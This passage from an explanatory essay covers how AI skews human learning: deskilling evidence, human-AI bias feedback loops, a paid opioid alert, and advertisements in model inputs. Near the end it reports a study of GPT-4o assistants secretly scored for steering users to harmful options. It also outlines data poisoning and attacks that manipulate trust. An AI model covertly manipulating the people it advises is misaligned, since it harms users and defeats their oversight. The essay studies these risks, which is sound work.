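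Novices who learned with AI and then worked alone raised fewer false alarms than novices who had no AI, but they detected about 75% of the cancers, against 79% for the group without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They also gained slightly less from pooling their judgments. He and colleagues simulated committees of three who decided by majority vote. Committees of AI-taught novices were right 73.3% of the time, 6.4 points below the 79.7% expected if their members' mistakes had been unrelated. For novices with no AI, the shortfall was 5.1 points. A second opinion from a colleague who learned on the same system may therefore be worth slightly less than it seems. The evidence is mixed, though, because the AI-taught committees were still more accurate than those without AI, and when an AI-taught novice misjudged a scan, an average of 41 others in the group had misjudged it too,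 compared with 47 in the group without AI.

People most likely learned a mistake in one set of experiments and a skill in the other because their starting abilities differed. Vicente and Matute's participants were already almost perfect, so a system that was wrong a sixth of the time could only make them worse. The novices in He and colleagues' experiments were right about two-thirds of the time, and the system was much better at the task than they were. Trainees can improve on average by learning from a flawed system and still pick up its particular errors. He and colleagues mainly report overall accuracy, which would not reveal those errors.

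### How a scenario generator works

In that experiment, doctors chose the cases and AI only annotated them. Generative AI can also write the cases, and armies are interested because preparing a large exercise takes experts a lot of work. Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, describe a system they designed with the US Army's staff college. Officers there practise planning by acting as the staff of a division, which receives its orders from a corps above it.

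Human authors start with what the officers should learn, such as how to cross a river or conduct a defence. They choose friendly forces and an enemy that will make this necessary, find suitable terrain, invent the events that led to war, and write the orders. Hans and colleagues divided this work into blocks that feed into one another, and gave AI one of three roles in each. AI may offer options for a human author to choose from, draft something for a human to check, or write the text by itself.

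They then built two of the blocks using GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The first predicts where each unit will be on a given day, in four steps:

1. A coordinating program looks up the unit's task, its last known position and any planned response to enemy action.
2. From these it infers where the unit is heading.
3. It studies a simplified map of obstacles and roads and picks a route, which need not be the shortest if that one invites an ambush.
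4. It estimates how far along the route the unit will have got.

A human expert is supposed to check these positions. The second block turns them into the paragraphs of the corps order on who moves where. Hans and colleagues classify this second step as a task that AI can do without human review.

The range of situations that such a system produces is one of several places where skew can enter. Hans and colleagues print a sample of the generated order next to a human expert's version. In the expert's text, the 25th Infantry Division attacks across a water obstacle and goes on to seize two objectives. The generated text reads fluently and mentions the objectives, but it leaves out the crossing, so a student who had only this passage would not know there was a river to cross. Other parts of the order might supply the missing information, and one sample is little evidence of how often this happens.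 The omission is still a concern because nobody is supposed to check this block.

How often a pattern appears in training scenarios also affects what officers learn. If the program that picks routes nearly always sends the enemy down the same kind of valley, officers who train on a hundred of its scenarios will come to expect the enemy there. Each scenario could be realistic, and a reviewer who read them one at a time would find nothing to correct. Human authors have habits too, but a college that employs several authors exposes its students to several sets of habits, whereas a popular generator could expose every student to the same set. Someone could also exploit these weaknesses to skew the training on purpose.

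The system may also influence which answer counts as right. One of the blocks is a table of planned responses to events, which the generator uses to determine what a unit should do if, say, the enemy breaks through. If instructors marked students against that table, any poor response in it would be marked correct. In the invented case, the platform made a poor answer count as correct by deducting a point for each faint shadow the trainee flagged.

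The umpire in a wargame shapes what players learn by deciding which moves succeed. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports on an experiment of 28 November 2025 in which language models umpired, explained the rules, helped players and ran whole factions. When AI played the game without people, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When people joined in, it taught the rules well but was less good at applying them accurately. Wrong rulings in a coherent story are bad for learners, because the story gives them no reason to doubt the rulings. In a third run, the organisers gave the AI the rules in a more structured format, and it followed them much better, which suggests that better preparation can fix part of the problem.

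In a study that Sánchez summarises, experts reviewed GPT-4's outlines of how 184 diseases typically arise and present. They judged 56% good enough for teaching, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably do better. Reviewers also need to check more than accuracy. A model could describe a disease correctly in every case it wrote and still make almost every patient a woman, so that students became slower to suspect the disease in men.

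None of this work measured what learners did later. Hans and colleagues compared texts, NATO's staff assessed the AI's performance in the game, and the medical experts graded outlines. A skewed set of generated cases could plausibly skew later decisions, given what Vicente and Matute found with much cruder material. But there is no direct evidence of how large the effect would be, how long it would last, or whether experience on the job would correct it.

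### Losing a skill, or never acquiring it

AI may also leave people less able to work alone, even when it teaches them nothing false. Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with AI. A beginner who relies on AI from the start may never develop the skill at all. The best evidence on both problems comes from colonoscopy, because doctors routinely record how often they find growths and hospitals can switch off the detection software.

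A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, whose results Sánchez reports, alarmed people. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced detection software. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

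*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three beginner doctors who had trained with detection software to three who had trained without it. The comparison covered the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did without AI after training.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Orzeszko and colleagues |
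|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced | 3 trained with AI, 3 without |
| Comparison | Before and after AI arrived | Before AI and after its removal | Two groups after training |
| Procedures without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 | 6,000 |
| Patients with a finding | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Inexperienced: 31.9%, then 36.3%. Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2% | 35.5% with AI training, 30.3% without |

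The three studies conflict less than their apparent results (a loss, no change and a gain) suggest, partly because they addressed different questions and partly because chance could have strongly affected each result.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the second period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the software. Both results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. The Polish study had no comparison group, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. If the loss was real, it occurred while the Polish doctors were each still doing about eleven colonoscopies a month without AI, which suggests that a little unaided practice does not prevent deskilling.

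The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, Pedersen and colleagues give an uncertainty range from roughly a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 2. The Polish range runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6. A true loss of 2 to 5 points would fit both ranges, as far as adenomas can be compared with polyps of a certain size. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Perhaps they paid it little attention and so had no reason to become dependent on it.

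The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% among the inexperienced Norwegians is mostly due to changes in who did the procedures, rather than learning. Three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, and all three had found relatively few polyps from the start. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's average would still have risen to about 36%. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found practically no change. They had planned for 688 procedures per phase in this group and got 476 in the last one, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. These doctors also gained more than a year of ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

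Orzeszko and colleagues have the most procedures but the weakest comparison. They treat 6,000 colonoscopies as independent evidence, but they are comparing only six doctors, three who trained with AI and three who didn't, and nobody assigned the training at random. The inexperienced Norwegians ranged from 22% to 46% before they had used any AI, so a gap of 5 points between two groups of three could easily arise by chance or from better mentors. The suggested mechanism is still interesting. Detection software raises many false alarms, and trainees who have to check each one may get into the habit of looking carefully. The doctors who had trained with AI did spend about a minute longer on the inspection, although inspection time was missing for 38% of the procedures.

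A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, followed doctors for three years after the software was introduced. Their unaided detection of adenomas did not decline. Doctors who were already good at it improved and the others stayed the same, but doctors may improve or decline over three years for many reasons besides the software.

There is a credible warning that doctors' unaided detection can fall while AI is in routine use, but no good evidence so far that the fall is permanent. The Norwegian trial does not rule out deskilling, nor does the Polish study prove that AI ruins doctors' skills. Settling the question would take a trial with many doctors, which would matter more than having many patients. It would randomly assign the doctors to work with or without AI and test all of them without it at regular intervals.

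The evidence that AI may prevent a skill from forming is stronger outside medicine. He et al. review experiments in which students who practised mathematics with a chatbot that gave complete solutions did worse once they lost access to it. Programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, particularly if they had let the AI write the code. The harm was concentrated among people who could copy an answer without working on the problem. The novices in He et al.'s own study also received the AI's answer, but they had to look at the scan and commit to a diagnosis, and a prize for the best performers gave them a reason to try. A trainee with a full worklist may have less reason to make that effort.

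Even a perfect study of detection rates would miss part of what went wrong in the radiologist's case. A doctor can find growths in as many patients as before while starting to overlook the kind that her software overlooks. None of the colonoscopy studies compared the growths that doctors missed with those that the software misses. Similarly, a hospital that tested the radiologist without the assistant might have found her overall score respectable, unless the test included enough faint shadows behind the collarbone, with diagnoses confirmed independently of the supplier's labels.

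## When people and AI learn each other's errors

The radiologist's report, which called the X-ray normal, went into the hospital's records. A developer improving its reading assistant may collect such reports, because they provide a qualified doctor's opinion on each of thousands of images. As Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) point out in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, finding the true diagnosis is often too costly, so companies typically use all the doctors' diagnoses, right or wrong. The next version of the assistant would then learn from a mistake that the current version helped cause.

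This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which human judgments train an AI system whose outputs then change human judgments. One full turn has four steps:

1. People make judgments that lean slightly in one direction.
2. A developer trains a model on those judgments, and the model leans the same way, perhaps further.
3. People work with the model, and their own judgments move towards its outputs.
4. The developer collects the new judgments and trains the next model on them.

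### One turn of the loop

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the first three steps. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new, evenly balanced arrays. The network classified 65% of them as more sad, a larger bias than in the answers it was trained on, which is known as bias amplification.

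Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them "more sad". For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. On average, 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same array, so the increase came from learning the network's error, as with Vicente and Matute's participants, and not from copying.

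The initial bias came partly from inexperience with the task. The original 50 people said "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block and 52% of the time afterwards. Their bias shrank with practice, but the network learned from all their answers, including the early ones. A developer that trains a model on the pooled reports of new and experienced radiologists would likewise include beginners' errors.

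### Why noisy labels make it worse

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network was so biased because people's answers were inconsistent. To test this, they trained the same kind of network on labels of different quality.

| Labels used for model training | Correct labels | Lean towards "more sad" in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
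| True labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

In the last row, the labels are random, so nothing in the faces helps to predict them and the best strategy is always to give the more common answer. A network that calls every array "more sad" will match 53% of the labels. With nearly perfect labels, the faces predict almost every label, and the network gains nothing by favoring the more common answer. People's answers fall between these extremes. If 55 people in 100 would call an ambiguous array sad, a network that picks the most likely answer will call it sad every time.

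The danger is therefore greatest in cases where experts disagree, such as faint shadows on an X-ray. If a slight majority of experts label a shadow "normal", the software can learn to give that answer every time, and collecting more such labels won't help if they lean the same way. An assistant that displays a probability could avoid some of this if the probability reflects how much the experts disagreed.

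### People learning from people

To test whether people alone would produce the same effect, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 people who studied the first group's answers and then judged ten new arrays each. These people said "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. When another 50 people worked with these human answers, their own bias did not change significantly.

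The researchers also ran the last stage with false descriptions of the source. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the source disagreed, and how far their own first answers moved from their starting level.

| Real source | Described as | Changed answer after disagreement | Increase in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
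| Human | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11% | 0.9 points |

How an answer was described mattered most for whether people accepted it immediately. People deferred to human answers described as AI almost as often as to real AI answers, but they learned less than half as much bias from the human answers. The bias they learned depended more on the answers themselves, probably because the network's bias was larger and more consistent. So telling staff to be sceptical of AI may reduce its influence more through advice than through training.

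The same process can also make people more accurate. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right, and saw an algorithm's estimate only after giving their own. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by 2 points. Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments where people worked with a single algorithm for longer. People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally strong. Radiologists' own accounts are therefore a poor way to find out whether their software has changed how they read scans.

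These were brief tasks for people recruited online, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasts. They got a similar result with Stable Diffusion, an ordinary image generator. After people saw its pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, they chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%.

### Beyond the first turn

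Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their experiment covers only one turn of the loop and omits the final step, retraining the network on the last group's answers. No published experiment appears to have run several full turns with real people and a retrained model. Existing studies either retrain the model repeatedly without human participants or follow people over several rounds without retraining the model.

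*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance* (2025), an example of the first kind, describes several rounds of model training on a mixture of real data and biased synthetic data. The gap between the salaries predicted for men and women widened, but every round added biased data, so some accumulation is unsurprising. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a three-round loop in which simulated people pass on the AI's reports without adding evidence. Models that had learned to consider where a report came from drifted much less. On the human side, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) follows a strategy from an AI through successive generations of people, but the AI enters only once.

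Sühr and colleagues come closest to measuring where a full loop would lead. Their approach is to test how well people perform with models of different quality. A new model trained on people's decisions will be better than the last if people improve on the last model's suggestions, and worse if they degrade them. Model quality stops changing when people's decisions are exactly as good as the suggestions they receive.

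Sühr and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which people choose which of 18 items to pack to get the most value within a weight limit. People working alone achieved 90.9% of the best possible value. With a poor model, which achieved 72% by itself, they reached 89.4%, and with the best model (92%) they reached 92.6%. So a company could start with the poor model, retrain it on people's decisions and end up at about 92%, in a short upward spiral. However, Sühr and colleagues inferred this from a single round using models trained on correct solutions, because training them on people's answers would have required successive experiments. Bad advice was also fairly easy to detect because participants could see the total value of each solution, whereas a radiologist has no such total to check.

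There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, checked whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved towards the views of language models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They did, but no more than would be expected if they were learning the truth. This is weak reassurance, because Spiro puts the chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated at only 23%, and the later predictions include some from as early as February 2023, before any of the three models used for comparison existed.

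*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that the feedback loop is already operating, and that many biases have increased with each generation of models. That may be true, but developers change so much else between generations that the increase alone does not prove that feedback is the cause.

### When a bias grows

A simple formula helps to show what the outcome depends on. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data from a real loop. It uses four quantities:

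- *h* is the human bias at the start of a turn.
- *k* is amplification, the AI's bias divided by the human bias.
- *L* is the learning rate, the share of the gap between themselves and the AI that people close.
- *c* is correction, the share of the human bias that outside evidence removes.

The AI's bias is *kh*, so the gap is *h*(*k* − 1). People close a share *L* of it, while outside evidence removes *ch*. The human bias after one turn is therefore

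*h*(1 + *L*(*k* − 1) − *c*).

The bias grows only if *L*(*k* − 1) is greater than *c*. Suppose people start with a bias of 3 points, the AI amplifies it by half (*k* = 1.5) and people close 40% of the gap (*L* = 0.4). Then *L*(*k* − 1) is 0.2. If outside evidence removes 10% of the bias per turn (*c* = 0.1), the bias grows by 10% each turn and reaches 7.8 points after ten turns. If it removes 30% (*c* = 0.3), the bias shrinks to about 1 point over the same ten turns. An AI that copied human bias exactly (*k* = 1) could sustain the bias but not increase it.

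Glickman and Sharot's results imply much larger values. Their network multiplied the bias by about five, and new participants closed about 40% of the gap on average. Without correction, a bias of 3 points would grow to 7.8 after one turn and 20 after two. The formula then breaks down, because the network's bias would have to be 100 points, and a network that always answers "sad" has a bias of only 50. Amplification therefore has to fall as the bias grows. Real loops may also level off for other reasons, or reverse if the AI is biased in the opposite direction to people. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, biased recommendations pulled people's decisions towards gender stereotypes or away from them, depending on the direction of the bias.

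For the radiologist, the correction term is the most worrying. If she flags a healthy shadow, a CT scan will probably show that she was wrong. If she misses a tumour, nobody orders a scan, and the record stays "normal" until the patient becomes ill and someone goes back to correct it. Outside evidence therefore corrects false alarms much more reliably than misses, and a model retrained on the records could learn to raise fewer alarms without learning what it had missed.

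### Loops through records

An AI system can distort the records that will train its successor even if a person approves every entry. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community discussions. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The resulting labels overlapped 40% with GPT-4's when people worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions first.

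The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary labels. The same model scored 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Labelling themes is subjective, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. But a developer who tested a model against the assisted labels could not tell whether a high score reflected the model's quality or its influence on the labellers.

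Records may also mislead because of what they leave out. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends an officer to one of two areas each day, choosing at random in proportion to the crimes on record. Only crimes the officer finds are added to the record, and each one makes another visit to that area more likely. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% in the second, patrols proportional to those rates would give the second area about 52% of visits, but in the long run the software sends every patrol there.

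Reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If such reports have half the weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area 46% of patrols, close to the correct 48%. With crime rates of 10% and 30%, it gives the first area 18%, when the correct share is 25%. Independent evidence therefore reduces the distortion a great deal but doesn't remove it, and this assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which is doubtful. Ensign and colleagues also propose that if the software sends officers to an area 90% of the time, it should discard 90% of the crimes they find there. In their simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares. A hospital would find this remedy harder to copy, since it knows which scans the assistant read but not how far the assistant changed each report.

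Predictions can also change the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. To adapt one of their mathematical examples, suppose that certain customers default 70% of the time when the bank treats them as average, with a predicted risk of 50%, and that each further point of predicted risk raises their actual default rate by 0.2 points. A model trained on the old records predicts 70%. The bank acts on this, and 74% default. The next model predicts 74%, 74.8% default, and the figures settle at 75%. The bank's predictions are now exactly right, although the bank caused 5 of those 75 points by treating these customers as riskier than average.

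Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. Retraining no longer changes the model because it is already the best fit to the data it produces. They prove that retraining reaches this state if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to a broad class of learning methods, however the data respond. But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. In a simulation described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a recommendation system started without bias, drifted away from what its users really liked and then settled at a constant error.

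In medicine, patients could die as a result. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model gives the patient a 9% chance of survival, doctors reserve an artificial lung for patients with at least 10%, and the patient dies without it. The death then goes into the data for the next model, which will predict even lower survival for such patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still be good at telling who will do well from who will do badly, so a hospital that checked only this kind of accuracy would keep using it.

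### Why shared errors defeat oversight

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and a reviewer who learned the job independently catches 70 of them. Another reviewer is just as skilled but learned from the same AI, and has come to share 60 of its errors. She catches 6 of those (10%) and 28 of the other 40 (70%), for a total of 34, less than half as many as the first reviewer. These numbers are invented, but any reviewer who shares most of the AI's errors and seldom notices the shared ones will catch far fewer than an equally skilled reviewer who learned independently.

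A second reviewer may not solve the problem. If two independently trained reviewers each catch 70% of the 100 errors and their lapses are unrelated, together they would catch 91. Two reviewers who share the same 60 errors would together catch about 48, even if their other lapses were unrelated.

Their agreement would also be misleading. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study systems that check labels by asking one reviewer after another. They prove that if the reviewers share a persistent bias, a system that treats their opinions as independent can come to rate a wrong label as almost certainly right. More reviews of the same kind may never reveal the mistake, because reviewers would approve the label whether it was right or just fitted their bias. A new label made from scratch or a different source of evidence can help. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews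 unreliable, a method that tracked this bias reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by about 5% on average, compared with one that tracked bias and correctness separately.

Replacing a human reviewer with a second AI may not provide independence either. Spiro gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect correlation. He cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The three companies' models evidently provided much less than three independent opinions, although they date from 2024 and results from forecasting may not apply to radiology.

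Hospitals may not notice the loss of oversight, because the easiest figure to collect is how often reviewers agree with the AI, and that figure will rise. Suppose the 100 errors occur among 1,000 X-rays, and both reviewers agree with 95% of the AI's correct readings. The independent reviewer will agree with the AI on 88.5% of all X-rays, and the one who shares its errors on 92.1%. A manager who saw the higher figure might well conclude that the software had become more reliable, or that the reviewer had become better at using it.

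## Deliberate influence by suppliers, attackers and hidden objectives

People can also skew teaching and advice on purpose, to make money or do harm, whereas nobody in the invented case wanted the radiologist to miss a tumour. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A drug company persuades doctors when it advertises openly, but manipulates them if it pays for a prompt that looks like neutral medical software.

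| Where the influence enters | What someone changes | Effect on the person deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's design | When an alert appears and which options it lists | She considers some options more often than she otherwise would |
| Model's data | The examples or labels that a model learns from | She gets wrong advice on one kind of case from a system that is otherwise reliable |
| Input for one case | The image, record or text that the model receives | She gets wrong advice on that case, or stops trusting the system |
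| Conversation | The aim that an assistant pursues | She takes one-sided advice for neutral help |
| Training material | The cases, labels or marks that learners see | She carries the bias into later decisions, including those she makes without AI |

The evidence on design and conversation is much better than the evidence on the rest.

### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for patient records and earned money from drug companies. In 2016 it added an alert about pain, which a drug company had agreed to pay nearly $1 million for. The alert was meant to increase sales of extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive painkillers. Practice Fusion later accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) about the deal as true. That document calls the payer "Pharma Co. X", but a Justice Department filing in another case names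 Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

When the companies began talking in 2013, they considered screening patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment. They dropped that idea in favour of an alert that would increase sales. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses because of public alarm about addiction, and Practice Fusion offered its software as a way to influence them. The targets were patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the drug company. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the estimated return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

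The drug company's director of online marketing designed the alert with Practice Fusion's clinical staff, including its chief medical officer. The salesman who earned a commission on the deal suggested changes that would make the alert sell more. The drug company's marketers wanted extended-release opioids added to the treatment options, and the chief medical officer approved the change despite having no experience treating pain.

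The alert followed fixed rules. It asked doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient scored four or more twice within three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the software suggested a longer pain questionnaire. It then called for a treatment plan and displayed a menu of nine entries, which presented opioids, including extended-release ones, as options equal to physical therapy or ordinary painkillers. The court papers describe nothing that learned from data, although Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) treated this as a case about artificial intelligence. The simplicity probably helped investigators, who could compare a written menu with written medical guidelines, whereas a language model slightly biased towards one drug would leave no such menu to compare.

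Doctors saw what looked like an ordinary clinical prompt. It did not disclose that a drug company had paid for it, that marketers had helped write it, or that its purpose was to increase sales. It also did not follow guidelines that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published four months before the launch, which staff at both companies had read. The guidelines recommended other treatments over opioids for chronic pain, and immediate-release opioids first when doctors did prescribe them.

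The alert appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison can't show how much the alert changed prescribing, because doctors who treat a lot of pain would see it more often and prescribe more opioids anyway. The companies' intent is not in doubt, but the number of patients they affected is unknown.

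### Who answered for it

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, just over $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture. The rest settled civil claims, including allegations that the company had made thirteen similar deals, which it did not admit, and that it had made false statements to get its software certified. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges on several conditions, including that Practice Fusion publish documents about the scheme and get an independent body's approval before using any sponsored alert again.

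The charges concerned kickbacks, meaning payments for recommending products that federal health programmes pay for. Prosecutors therefore didn't have to prove that the alert had misled a particular doctor or harmed a particular patient. (The European Union's ban on manipulative AI starts from the influence itself, which is harder to prove.)

Allscripts, which bought Practice Fusion in 2018, said the conduct predated the purchase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). The contract did, but the alert kept running until spring 2019.

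AP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) reports that Purdue's own case lasted until April 2026, when a judge sentenced the company for several offences, including its payments to the records vendor. The guilty plea and civil settlement carried $8.3 billion in penalties, but the government agreed to collect only $225 million in exchange for Purdue settling thousands of other lawsuits. A new company with a public purpose was to replace Purdue. Prosecutors charged no employees or owners. The Practice Fusion agreement was also with the company, and the statement of facts identifies the people who designed and approved the alert only by number.

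The courts held the organisation to account as a whole, which is one of Bovens's four ways around the problem of many hands. This produced large payments and a detailed public record, but it did not make the chief medical officer explain publicly why he or she had approved a menu that conflicted with the CDC's guidelines.

### Advertising in AI tools for doctors

OpenEvidence, a free AI tool that depends on drug advertising, answers doctors' clinical questions from medical journals and guidelines. About 65% of US doctors use it, according to a May 2026 NBC News report relayed by SoylentNews. The company expects $400 million to $500 million from advertising in 2026, according to Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, a Swedish article based on Financial Times reporting. Selling advertisements openly is very different from taking a secret payment for an alert, and there is no public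 evidence that OpenEvidence's advertisers affect its answers.

An advertisement in a model's input can affect the model's answer. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same clinical cases with and without a clearly labelled drug advertisement in front. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug 35.0% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. For four combinations of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%. When the models recommended the advertised drug in written answers, they mentioned the advertisement only 30% of the time.

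The advertisements mostly changed which of several reasonable drugs a model picked, and did not clearly increase recommendations of inferior drugs. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* adds that in an earlier version of the study, Google's models changed most and Anthropic's hardly at all. The researchers did not test doctors. A company could avoid the problem by showing advertisements on the screen but keeping them out of the model's input.

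The result is still a problem for human oversight. A doctor who carefully checks such a recommendation will find that the drug is suitable, so she has nothing to correct. The influence shows up only if someone runs the same cases with and without the advertisement and compares how often the drug is recommended. A developer or hospital could do that, but a doctor seeing a single patient could not.

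### Poisoned data, altered inputs and attacks on trust

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training examples so that it goes wrong on a chosen kind of case. The model's overall accuracy may hardly change, so the user may have good reason to trust its wrong answers. The bad labels in the invented case had this effect by accident. An attacker can also manipulate the input for a single case, changing an image or a record in a way that a person would probably not notice but that changes the model's output.

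Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, point out that when a person makes the final decision, an attack that fools the model succeeds only if the person accepts the wrong output. Researchers have mostly ignored this step. Fan and colleagues screened 9,275 papers on attacks that use altered inputs and found nine that dealt meaningfully with the people using the system.

An attacker may try to raise or lower a person's trust in a system. If a system has been accurate for a while, people check it less, and one serious error can then get through. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with radiologists had this structure, although its purpose was research. An attacker can also cause a few conspicuous errors so that people abandon a system that is usually right, deliberately producing algorithm aversion. Someone who wanted a crew to ignore a warning system might not need to disable it if the crew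 had already learned from enough false alarms to disregard it.

These two aims conflict, because an attacker who causes too many errors loses the ability to mislead people later. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, attacking more often was not always more effective, and timing mattered a great deal. But they simulated the people too, so the results depend on assumptions about how trust rises and falls.

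An attack on trust would also leave a misleading record. If a doctor rejected good advice because of errors that an attacker had planted earlier, the case file would show that she had overruled a correct recommendation. A tribunal that looked only at that file would probably conclude that she was careless or stubborn.

### Assistants with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an assistant secretly works against the person it is advising. The 233 participants considered made-up purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or made-up emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant for at least ten turns.

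All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to help the user. Another had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third assistant had the same scoring system plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Assistant | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the good option | Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | Emotional problems: switched to the good option |
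|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral assistant, which would make the difference smaller but still large.)

Giving the assistant a list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people switched to a harmful option. Apparently, anyone who can write an assistant's instructions could steer people this way without knowing any psychology. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, but some noticed something odd, particularly when shopping. There, 13% of those whose assistant had a hidden aim but no list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

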